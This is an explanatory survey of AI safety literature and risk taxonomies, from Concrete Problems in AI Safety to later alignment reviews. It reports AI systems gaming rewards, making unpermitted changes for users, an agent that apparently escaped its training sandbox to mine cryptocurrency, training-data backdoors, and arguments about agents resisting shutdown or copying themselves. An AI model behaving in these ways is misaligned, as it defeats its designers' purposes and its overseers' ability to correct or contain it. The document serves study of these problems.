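# Surveys and taxonomies of AI safety research and AI risk

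## What a literature survey of AI safety is

A literature survey of AI safety gathers and organises existing writing on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how people might prevent it. Researchers have published such surveys since the 2010s, and forum writers and governments later began publishing them too. These surveys are based on reading documents, not on questioning people.

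Surveys are needed because writing on AI safety is scattered across conference papers, company reports, forum posts and preprints (papers posted before peer review), and its writers share no settled vocabulary. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) complain in *The AI Risk Repository* that one word can name several different risks. Most surveys therefore include a taxonomy, a set of named categories, often arranged in levels, for sorting what the survey found. Two taxonomies can seem to compete when they sort different kinds of things.

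### Problems, risks and agendas

Some surveys sort research problems, some sort risks and some sort research agendas. A research problem is a question or technical difficulty that researchers try to solve. A risk is the possibility of an unwanted event connected with the development or use of AI. A research agenda is a group of research problems that people with shared methods or aims pursue together. The same machine behaviour, such as reward hacking, can appear under all three headings.

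Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule gives the system's actions a number, the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more frequent. The rule only approximates what the designer wants, and reward hacking occurs when the system finds a way to score well that defeats the designer's purpose. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. It might disable its own vision and then find none. They treated this as the research problem of how to specify an objective that the system cannot game, a description that leaves out who would be harmed and how likely the harm is.

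Slattery and colleagues classify risks, and one category in their taxonomy is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. This category covers systems that act against people's wishes and perhaps deceive them or seek power. Its description includes reward hacking as one way such misbehaviour gets into a system during development.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly catalogue by the research firm Arb Research, lists "inoculation prompting" as one agenda. Developers who use this method tell a model during training to misbehave in some mild way, for example by cheating on a flawed test. They worry that a model that picks up one minor form of misbehaviour will become more inclined to all the others, and they hope that misbehaviour on request will not spread like that. The flaw in the reward may remain, so an agenda can bear on a problem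 without solving it. Many agendas can also bear on the same problem. The review matches 24 agendas to the problem that human values are hard to specify, and six to the problem that a system with a goal has reason to resist shutdown.

The 2016 example of reward hacking involved a fictional robot. At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI listed reward hacking among the behaviours seen in that year's reasoning models and coding agents.

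Many lists of risks are also ambiguous because they mix harms with hazards. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) follows an international engineering standard in defining a harm as a damaging event or development, and a hazard as a source or situation that could lead to one. The robot's faulty scoring rule is a hazard because it could lead to a harm, such as somebody slipping on the spill the robot can no longer see.

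Four terms for risks recur throughout this literature:

- Misuse is harm that a person brings about deliberately with an AI system, as when a fraudster clones a voice.
- Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. The self-blinding robot is a small case.
- A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the lasting loss of human control over events.
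- An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but if civilisation recovered it would not be an existential one.

"Misuse" and "misalignment" describe causes of harm, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe its size. A pandemic that someone engineered with the help of AI would be both misuse and a catastrophe, so it would fit two categories in a taxonomy that puts misuse and catastrophe at the same level.

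### Kinds of review

*A typology of reviews* (Grant and Booth, 2009) distinguishes fourteen kinds of review in health research by their methods of searching for, appraising, synthesising and analysing literature. Most of these kinds have little relevance to this report.

In a narrative review, the authors choose works by their own judgement, without a stated search procedure. A specialist who works this way can connect ideas that share no keyword. But Grant and Booth point out that authors may omit significant parts of the literature without noticing, or select only work that supports their view of the world. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher, warns that its list probably leans towards the areas its author knew best.

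A systematic review reports how it searched, its inclusion criteria (the rules that decide which works it covers) and how many works it kept and dropped, so that another team could repeat it. The method comes from medicine. Grant and Booth trace it to James Lind, who in the eighteenth century went through everything in print on scurvy and found that he first had "to remove a great deal of rubbish".

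A meta-review, which Grant and Booth call an umbrella review, uses other reviews or classifications as its sources. It can cover a large field quickly because it does not involve a search for primary studies, but it will miss any risk that those sources omit.

Grant and Booth do not list the expert assessment, in which a government or other body asks a panel of specialists to weigh the evidence and report on it. Readers trust an expert assessment mainly because of who sat on the panel and how the members handled their disagreements. The panel can offer judgements about how likely or serious something is, which a classification of the literature alone cannot provide.

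### The steps of a systematic review

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard checklist of 27 items to report in a systematic review. Slattery and colleagues produced a meta-review, but they found their sources by a systematic search, so their work illustrates the main steps.

They began with a search string, a formula that a database compares with titles, abstracts and keywords. It required a term for AI, one of "framework", "review" or a form of "taxonomy", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They ran it on the academic index Scopus and seven preprint servers on 4 April 2024. Strings like this return far too many irrelevant papers. For example, the abstract of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* matches the string, partly because Amodei and colleagues write that they "review previous work".

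The next step was screening, in which people read titles and abstracts and discard plainly irrelevant records. The database search had returned 13,171 records, too many to read, so two screeners used software that learned from their decisions and moved promising records to the front of the queue. Their stopping rules included reaching 50 irrelevant records in a row. At that point, one paper they already knew to be relevant was still several thousand places down the queue. After they switched to a different model, the paper appeared within two records. Later citation searches and expert suggestions brought the total to 17,288 unique records, of which the team screened 7,945 and left 9,343 unread.

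The team applied the inclusion criteria to the full text of 91 documents. A document had to propose a structured classification of AI risks that covered multiple sectors and locations. The team excluded theses, commentaries and documents not in English. It had publicly registered its plan beforehand, and later added exclusions for documents about a single category of risk and for documents about sources of risk or methods of risk assessment. Reviewers often adjust their rules in this way, and registration lets readers see the changes.

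Forty-three documents remained, and later recommendations added 31, for a total of 74. A flow diagram shows these numbers as a chain of boxes from the first search to the final set. Adding up the diagram's figures by source gives 21 documents from the database search, 13 from citation searches, and 40, more than half, from people who suggested them. A systematic review can therefore rely on personal knowledge nearly as much as a narrative one does, but its reader can find this out. According to an assessment cited in *PRISMA2020*, a paper on software for drawing flow diagrams, only half of the systematic reviews examined had one. Page and colleagues add that their checklist is a guide to reporting and that nobody should use it to grade the quality of a review.

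The last step is coding, in which the reviewers copy out the relevant items, here 1,725 risks, and assign each to a category according to written definitions.

### What makes a taxonomy good

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, define a taxonomy as a set of one or more dimensions, each with at least two possible values. The values on each dimension must be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that every object has exactly one of them. They also ask that a taxonomy be concise enough for a person to hold in mind, rich enough to tell its objects apart, open to new categories when new kinds of object appear, and explanatory, so that someone who knows an object's place in it learns something about the object.

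A taxonomy's categories should not overlap, should leave nothing out, should be few enough to use, and should be open to revision. Nickerson and colleagues note that keeping the number of categories small can conflict with telling objects apart, and the other requirements conflict too. Suppose a taxonomy has two categories, misuse and misalignment. A criminal tells an AI agent to break into one company's network, and the agent also attacks three others without being told to. Both categories fit. The authors can add a third category for mixed cases, but the list will grow with every new mixture. They can classify the incident by its first cause, but then the count omits the agent's own contribution. Or they can allow two labels per incident, but then the categories overlap and the percentages no longer add up to a hundred.

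An "Other" category makes any list complete, but it can fill up quickly. When Slattery and colleagues classified the risks in their collection by whether they arose intentionally or unintentionally, 30 per cent went into "Other". Revising the categories means that counts made with the old ones can no longer be compared with new counts.

Nickerson and colleagues conclude that a taxonomy can be more or less useful for a given purpose, but that none is "correct". A buyer who cares about processing power and a buyer who cares about ease of use need different classifications of the same computers. Likewise, a court that has to assign blame for an AI incident needs categories of cause, while an engineer needs categories of technical fault. This view seems right, but it makes it hard to show that a taxonomy is bad. The only sufficient test of usefulness they offer is whether other people use the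 taxonomy, which they admit is circular.

### Measuring agreement

One property of a taxonomy can be put to an experiment. If its categories are clear, different people working separately should put the same item in the same category, and how often they do so is the inter-rater agreement. Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into misuse and accident, with these results:

| | Second person: misuse | Second person: accident |
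|---|---|---|
| First person: misuse | 30 | 10 |
| First person: accident | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 80 incidents, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Some of that would have happened if both had been guessing. The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a measure in 1960, Cohen's kappa, that takes this share out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each person chose misuse 40 per cent of the time and accident 60 per cent. Two people guessing at those rates would both pick misuse in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of cases and both pick accident in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so they would agree by chance in 0.52 of cases. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the usual scale 0.58 counts as "moderate", but McHugh, in a 2012 guide to the statistic, calls that scale too lenient and treats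 anything below 0.60 as inadequate.

Kappa falls sharply when one category is rare. If the two people had agreed on 5 cases of misuse and 75 accidents, with the same 20 disagreements split evenly, the observed agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would rise to 0.745 and kappa would drop to about 0.22. McHugh describes a real laboratory comparison with 94.2 per cent agreement and a kappa of only 0.555, and doubts that the laboratory's director could judge from either number alone whether the readings were sound. Kappa's correction for chance assumes that people guess, and do so independently, which trained coders mostly do not. McHugh advises reporting both percentage agreement and kappa.

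Before they started, Slattery and colleagues' two screeners tested themselves on 23 records and agreed on 21, or 91 per cent. Most records in such a search are irrelevant, so two people who rejected nearly everything would agree most of the time. If each had kept two records, with only one in common, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have been about 0.45. The test covered only which documents to read, and they state that they have not yet checked whether outsiders can apply the taxonomy's categories consistently.

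### Seven surveys, seven methods

Seven surveys, each produced in a different way, show how much the method shapes the result. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, is a short list of research problems that six researchers picked because they thought them ready for experiments. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, is a narrative review of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside sort possible disasters by cause and use scenarios to argue for the classification. *The AI Risk Repository* is the meta-review.

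Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) is a systematic review that counts the topics researchers work on in peer-reviewed papers. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a catalogue of research agendas. It covers forum posts as well as papers, and its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. The *International AI Safety Report* is an expert assessment written for governments by a large panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

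## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and later problem lists

Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, when much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought that such scenarios led to loose speculation and were not needed to discuss accidents. AI systems of the time played Atari games and Go, and the experiments proposed in the paper mostly involve toy environments, video games and speech recognisers. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), which announced the paper, described the paper's five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

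### Accidents, sorted by where they start

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system produces harmful and unexpected results. Because the definition depends on the designer's intention, it excludes a robot that steals because a burglar built it to steal.

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. First, the designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that the system would do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Negative side effects and reward hacking belong here. Second, the designer may know the right objective, or at least be able to ask a person to judge each case, but find it impractical to do so often. They call this problem scalable oversight. Third, the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong, either because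 the system tries something dangerous while it learns (safe exploration) or because it meets conditions its training did not cover (distributional shift).

The scheme is useful because the source of a failure suggests how to fix it. More data may help a robot that has never seen a cat, but it will only make a robot with the wrong objective better at pursuing that objective. The categories overlap, though. Amodei and colleagues note that a substitute that is easier to evaluate than the true objective may leave out side effects that a thorough evaluation would have penalised, so the same accident, such as a broken vase, can fit two categories.

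### Negative side effects

The cleaning robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot has no reason to avoid the vase. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone.

Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty on change in general. The simplest version penalises the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the room's present state, s_i, and its starting state, s_0. A robot with this penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing can cause harm if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends heavily on how one measures distance, since a spinning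 fan can count as a constant feature of the room or as a constantly changing one.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising an agent's influence, measured by how much information its possible actions carry about the future state of its surroundings. This measure can understate impact, since a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for one bit at most. The penalty could also lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

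Researchers have since measured side effects in agents that handle people's email and files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the model changed something without the user's permission, for example by cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. The share was 12.8 per cent among runs that met the user's goal, but the scoring counts every run on an ambiguous request as having met its goal. On clear requests, it was 4.1 per cent. The researchers avoided having to define "change" by listing the permitted changes for each task. That is feasible for 201 tasks, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could write such a list for a whole environment. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) covers the same fault in coding agents and calls it "harmful success", where the user sees that the job is done and does not notice the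 deleted files.

### Reward hacking

Besides disabling its own vision, the robot could game its reward in other ways. If a designer notices that good cleaning goes with heavy use of bleach and rewards the robot for the bleach it uses, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Feedback loops can have a similar effect, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type and makes them more popular still, until clicks no longer indicate which adverts people find useful. An agent that can reach the sensor or circuit that computes its reward can also alter it.

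Amodei and colleagues list these causes to counter the view that each case is one designer's mistake. If the causes are general, general remedies may exist, but each one they suggest has a gap. Capping the reward discourages extreme strategies but does not stop a robot from shutting its eyes. Designers could plant "trip wires", loopholes that a well-behaved agent would not use, and stop any agent that used one. However, a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap.

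Language models now hack rewards in games that researchers built to study the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used a set of small grid games from 2017 in which the player sees one score and a hidden score measures what the experimenters want. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect points instead of going round the course. Training smaller models on the visible score raised that score but did not improve the hidden one.

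They conclude that the main cause is optimising a proxy rather than unclear instructions. Their own check casts some doubt on this. The prompts had not stated the purpose of the game, and when they told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, more than half of the way to the best model's 48. So some of the apparent hacking came from not knowing the task. The training result is harder to explain this way. It also matters beyond games, because the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models that learn to exploit rewards in training may go on to commit sabotage.

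### Scalable oversight

The robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object. The designer wants to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the robot's work carefully for a few hours, but that would take too long for every training example. Training has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible.

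Amodei and colleagues turned this into a testable problem, which they called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small share of its attempts, perhaps a random 10 per cent, but the experimenters judge it on all of them. A good learner would find easily obtained signals that predict the detailed evaluation. For example, it might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" is a fair guide. They hoped this would also encourage openness, since a robot that hides a mess under the rug makes that answer less reliable to learn from.

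In the 2016 paper, scalable oversight was difficult because judging the office properly took the user too much time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper for the term but defines it as the supervision of systems more intelligent than humans. This is a harder problem because extra time does not help a judge who cannot follow the work at all.

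One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI system picks the winner. Carro and colleagues found that debates raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The initial accuracy was low partly because they arranged for about half of the judges to hold a mistaken belief about the topic beforehand, and the final accuracy was not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Weaker AI judges gained little in most settings and sometimes did worse. Debate may still be useful in training. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI system's feedback.

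### Safe exploration

A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it does not know. The cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet, and random exploration could lead it to do either. Amodei and colleagues point out that very little knowledge is often enough to avoid the most dangerous actions. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

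Engineers in 2016 usually handled the dangers of exploration with fixed rules. A robot helicopter that came too close to the ground would switch to a programmed climb. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Alternatives include having the agent practise in simulation, or letting it explore freely within limits where it can recover from mistakes, as when a drone flies high enough for someone to rescue it. A person could also approve risky actions, but the agent may need to take too many, or act too quickly, for anyone to judge them.

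Researchers affiliated with Alibaba encountered the problem when ROME, the agent they present in *Let It Flow* (2025), tried to mine cryptocurrency during training. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), nobody had told it to do this, and it had also opened a hidden connection from inside the system to an outside computer. The intended sandbox, an enclosed environment for such training, did not contain it, and the researchers learned of the behaviour from security alarms.

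### Distributional shift

A robot that has learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals may do a lot of damage in an office. If the office has pets and the robot has never seen one, it may try to wash them with soap. Amodei and colleagues call the distribution of situations in training p₀ and the distribution in use p\*. They want a system that moves from p₀ to p\* to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. They had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones, often with high confidence in their mistakes.

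One classical remedy assumes that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input does not, so p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x), where x is the input and y the answer. It then weights each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x). If noisy recordings make up 5 per cent of the training data but 50 per cent of actual use, each noisy recording counts ten times. When the two distributions are far apart, a few examples get enormous weights and the estimates become useless. A worse problem for safety is that testing the assumption requires correct answers from the new setting, which are usually missing, so the method can fail without anyone noticing.

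*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that training on huge amounts of text has generally made models more robust than earlier ones, but that they remain vulnerable to many of the shifts that occur in real products, including long inputs and long conversations. In Çağatan and Zhao's grid games, all four models almost solved a navigation task, but in another game, where the layout changed between training and test, even the best model averaged −6.5 points when the maximum was about 40.

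### What the list leaves out

Amodei and colleagues name six related topics that they leave to others: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They use "abuse" to mean misuse and distinguish it from security by who controls the system. Fooling someone else's face recogniser is a security problem, while training one's own "smart hacker" program to attack people is abuse.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" excludes misuse by definition, because a hacking program that hacks does what its designer intended. It excludes many effects on society for a similar reason, since software that puts translators out of work may function exactly as planned. Amodei and colleagues state these limits and say they support work on the missing topics, so it is hard to fault them for not covering every AI risk. But the list became a standard reference, and a reader who takes "AI safety" to mean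 these five problems will overlook the risks it leaves out.

### Three problems against real cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) asked whether the categories describe real failures. They matched three of the five to deployed systems.

For safe exploration they chose two fatal car crashes because, they argued, both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator, who was there to intervene, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, after failing to distinguish the truck's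 white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any time but did not, and investigators named overreliance on automation as a key cause.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. They argue that a "side effect" may be a harm that a powerful company knowingly imposes on other people, and that harm can come from building a system as well as from running it. Their examples of harm from building include the underpayment of data labellers and the energy that training consumes.

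Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it drew on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. They add that it could not adapt when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment based on four patients' results. However, the drug cannot explain why the hospital gave up on Watson, because they date the discovery to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the end of the project.

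The Netflix case gives the criticism little support, since Amodei and colleagues had set privacy aside and no learning system acted in it. In the Watson case, no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients, so it hardly counts as an accident under the 2016 definition. The car crashes fit safe exploration only loosely, and the failure to recognise a pedestrian or a truck looks at least as much like distributional shift.

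But the crashes also support the strongest part of the argument. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where "in the process" things went wrong, and their process covers the objective and the learning. It leaves out the manager who never checks on the drivers. When they discuss human oversight, they worry that the machine will ask too often or act too fast, but they do not consider a supervisor who has stopped paying attention. Anyone who used the scheme to investigate the Uber crash would find the software fault but miss what the official investigators thought decisive. Three hand-picked cases cannot show how common such causes are, but they do show that the scheme misses some.

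The disagreement is part of a wider one between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes this wider disagreement as persistent and as a growing influence on which risks governments and companies prioritize.

### Unsolved Problems in ML Safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the 2016 paper's scheme, grouping twelve problems by the kind of protection a solution would offer instead of by where the design went wrong. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the 2016 paper's six authors, also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

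They explain the grouping by analogy with a wet floor. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable to a hazard, just as young adults are harmed less by a fall than the elderly are. Monitoring reduces exposure to the hazard, as a warning sign does by keeping people off the wet patch. Systemic safety improves the surroundings in which AI systems operate, as a fan does by drying the floor. The fourth group, alignment, makes the system itself less hazardous. The 2016 problems map onto the new list roughly as follows.

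| 2016 problem | Place in the 2021 list |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | "Unintended consequences", under alignment |
| Reward hacking | "Proxy gaming", under alignment |
| Scalable oversight | No heading of its own; related work on honest outputs (monitoring) and on checking difficult claims (alignment) |
| Safe exploration | No heading of its own; related work on constraints and caution (alignment) |
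| Distributional shift | "Black swans and tail risks", under robustness, and "anomaly detection", under monitoring |

Much of what Hendrycks and colleagues added concerns people with bad intentions, whom the 2016 definition had excluded. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a face recognition system by tampering with its training data, so that it grants access to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Anomaly detectors might catch malicious users. Another addition was a response to unexpected abilities in large language models. GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic as it grew, without being explicitly trained to, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted developers to scan new models for dangerous abilities as they would for backdoors. They also added systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to defend computer networks and to give political leaders better forecasts in a crisis.

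This partly addresses Raji and Dobbe's concerns. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss operators who stop responding to alarms because too many are false, and companies that cut corners under competitive pressure, with Boeing's 737 MAX as their example. But nearly all the remedies they propose are machine-learning tools, which they say they chose to suit technical readers. Better anomaly detection would not have made Uber's managers look at the recordings. The list also still omits privacy and fairness.

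They rated each problem from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability, and called the result a rough sketch. Unintended consequences, the successor to side effects, received the highest rating for neglect and the lowest for tractability. The ratings rest on their own judgement, and they state no procedure for assigning them.

They also shaped the paper for machine-learning researchers, who like a list of open problems. Hendrycks later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that many of those readers would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post presents many of the same areas as ways to reduce that risk. So a list of research problems can appeal to people who disagree about what is at stake, but it does little to help them settle the disagreement.

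New lists have continued to appear. Everitt, Lea and Hutter merged the 2016 problems with several other lists in their 2018 review, and governments now sponsor their own lists, such as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting that May. The 2016 terms also still appear in tests of current models. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) include reward hacking, side effects, distribution shift and scalable oversight among 94 dimensions of risk, and describe them as classic. They list scalable oversight as a risk, although Amodei and colleagues had used the term for a research goal.

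## The AGI Safety Literature Review and later alignment surveys

Amodei and colleagues chose problems that researchers could study in the AI systems of 2016. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) surveyed writing about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody had built. They compared studying AGI safety early to putting up earthquake-safe buildings, which a city may do even if an earthquake is unlikely, and they thought AGI had more than a small chance of arriving and of causing a catastrophe. They also found the question of how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves interesting in its own right.

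### The predecessor

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* was intended partly to update *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), by Sotala and Yampolskiy, which had appeared online in December 2014 and cited more than 300 works. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two routes to disaster. In the gradual one, companies replace workers with cheaper AGIs, and people leave more and more decisions to them until those decisions are hard to take back. In the sudden one, AGIs quickly become far more numerous or more intelligent, perhaps because they design faster hardware or improve their own software. On either route, an AGI could be dangerous without being hostile. For example, an AGI built to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to supply.

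Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposed responses into actions by society, external constraints on an AGI, and designs that make an AGI safe from within. The proposals for society ranged from doing nothing to banning AGI, and the external constraints included confinement. Sotala and Yampolskiy's preferred medium-term responses included regulation, confinement, "oracles" that only answer questions, and merging humans with machines. For the long term, they preferred AGIs that learn human values and AGIs with human-like minds.

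By 2018 the emphasis had shifted to value learning, which takes up more of Everitt, Lea and Hutter's "AGI Safety Literature Review" than any other kind of safety design. The review lists confinement and oracles under "Other", and merging with machines no longer appears.

### Nine agendas, seven clusters

Everitt and colleagues organised their review by problem. They began with six published agendas. The broadest, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI), covered social as well as technical questions. Two came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one on the mathematical foundations of AGI and one on machine learning. The other three were the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which the review lists under OpenAI; a set of test problems from DeepMind; and a list from the University of California, Berkeley, in which the link to AGI had "all but vanished". Everitt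 and colleagues then used recent publications to infer the agendas of three more institutions: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and their own university, the Australian National University. A diagram links related problems across the agendas, and the text names seven clusters.

| Cluster | The question | Agendas named |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | How can designers give an AGI the goals they want it to have? | MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI |
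| Reliability | How do we make an agent that keeps the goals we gave it? | MIRI, DeepMind |
| Corrigibility | If we made a mistake, will the agent cooperate when we try to fix it? | MIRI, DeepMind |
| Security | How do we protect an AGI against adversaries? | Berkeley, DeepMind |
| Safe learning | How can an AGI avoid fatal mistakes while it learns? | DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley |
| Intelligibility | How can we build agents whose decisions we understand? | Berkeley, MIRI, DeepMind |
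| Societal consequences | What will AGI do to law, the economy, politics and war? | FLI |

Only one agenda covers the last cluster, so it does not really recur. "AGI Safety Literature Review" places four problems from the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in two of the clusters. Reward hacking and side effects are under value specification, and safe exploration and distributional shift are under safe learning.

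One proposed remedy for value specification is to let the agent learn its reward function instead of having a designer write it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches an expert and infers what reward the expert seems to be pursuing. Researchers used this method to teach a helicopter acrobatics, and it flew better than the pilot it had observed. But people do not always act in line with their aims. Someone who eats cake may want cake, or may want to lose weight and fail to act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2017 that an observer can learn nothing about a person's reward function from behaviour without some assumption about how the person is irrational.

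Reliability includes whether an agent would change its own goals. According to an old argument, it would not. An agent that wants paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if it came to want staples instead, which is a loss by its current goals. Everitt, Hutter and two co-authors found in 2016 that this argument needs three assumptions: the agent judges possible futures by its current goals, it predicts how a change of goals would affect its later behaviour, and the goals themselves do not favour a change. Several common reinforcement learning methods break one of the first two assumptions, so the argument does not show that agents trained with them would keep their goals.

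An agent that protects its goals may also resist people's attempts to correct those goals, which is the problem of corrigibility. The review describes ways to make an agent indifferent to being shut down, or to make it act as if shutdown would never happen. Another approach makes the agent uncertain about its own reward, so that it treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that it should be off.

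For example, suppose a robot believes that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to an owner who always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. But if the owner judges wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth only 6 − 10e. Once e passes 0.4, the robot expects to serve the owner better by ignoring the switch. Everitt and colleagues report a debate about whether this behaviour is desirable or a flaw.

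The review gives the other technical clusters much less space. Under security, it describes a method that could verify the behaviour of neural networks with 300 nodes, and calls this a breakthrough. Today's language models are vastly larger. Under safe learning, it notes that a standard game-playing agent makes around a million catastrophic mistakes in training, such as jumping off a cliff. In one experiment, a second network learned to block dangerous actions. It prevented every catastrophe in simple games, but only a significant fraction of them in more complex ones.

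### Less noticed problems

Everitt and colleagues add five problems that had attracted less attention. One is that an AGI might create subagents by starting copies of itself on other machines to help with its task. If somebody then shut down the original, the copies might carry on and make more copies. A related problem is that an AGI running in many copies at once is no longer a single agent, although most theory assumes it is.

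Two more problems concern the standard picture of an agent that receives observations and sends out actions. This picture separates the agent from its environment, which is unrealistic because a robot is part of the world it acts on. An agent that reasons about its own reasoning also runs into paradoxes of self-reference. Probability theory is little help here because it assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, so it provides no sensible way to bet on the fiftieth digit of π before calculating it.

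Another problem comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An ideal predictor considers every possible explanation of its data, and some of those explanations contain simulated agents. These agents might have reason to skew the predictions to influence whoever relies on them. Everitt and colleagues doubt that this would affect any practical system, but they include these problems because they think safety researchers should guard against anything that is not guaranteed to go right. They also suggest that the biggest safety problem may be one nobody has thought of.

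### How the authors chose their literature

The review doesn't give a search procedure or inclusion criteria, so a reader cannot tell which works Everitt, Lea and Hutter considered but left out. A simple check for bias is to count how often they cite themselves. The reference list has 210 entries, one of which is the review itself. Of the other 209, Everitt or Hutter wrote or co-wrote 13 (about 6 per cent), and Lea wrote none.

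That is a modest share for specialists in a small field, but those 13 works influence the review more than their number suggests. The review adopts Shane Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Its main formal model of AGI is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical description of the most intelligent agent possible under that definition. Everitt also co-authored the DeepMind agenda.

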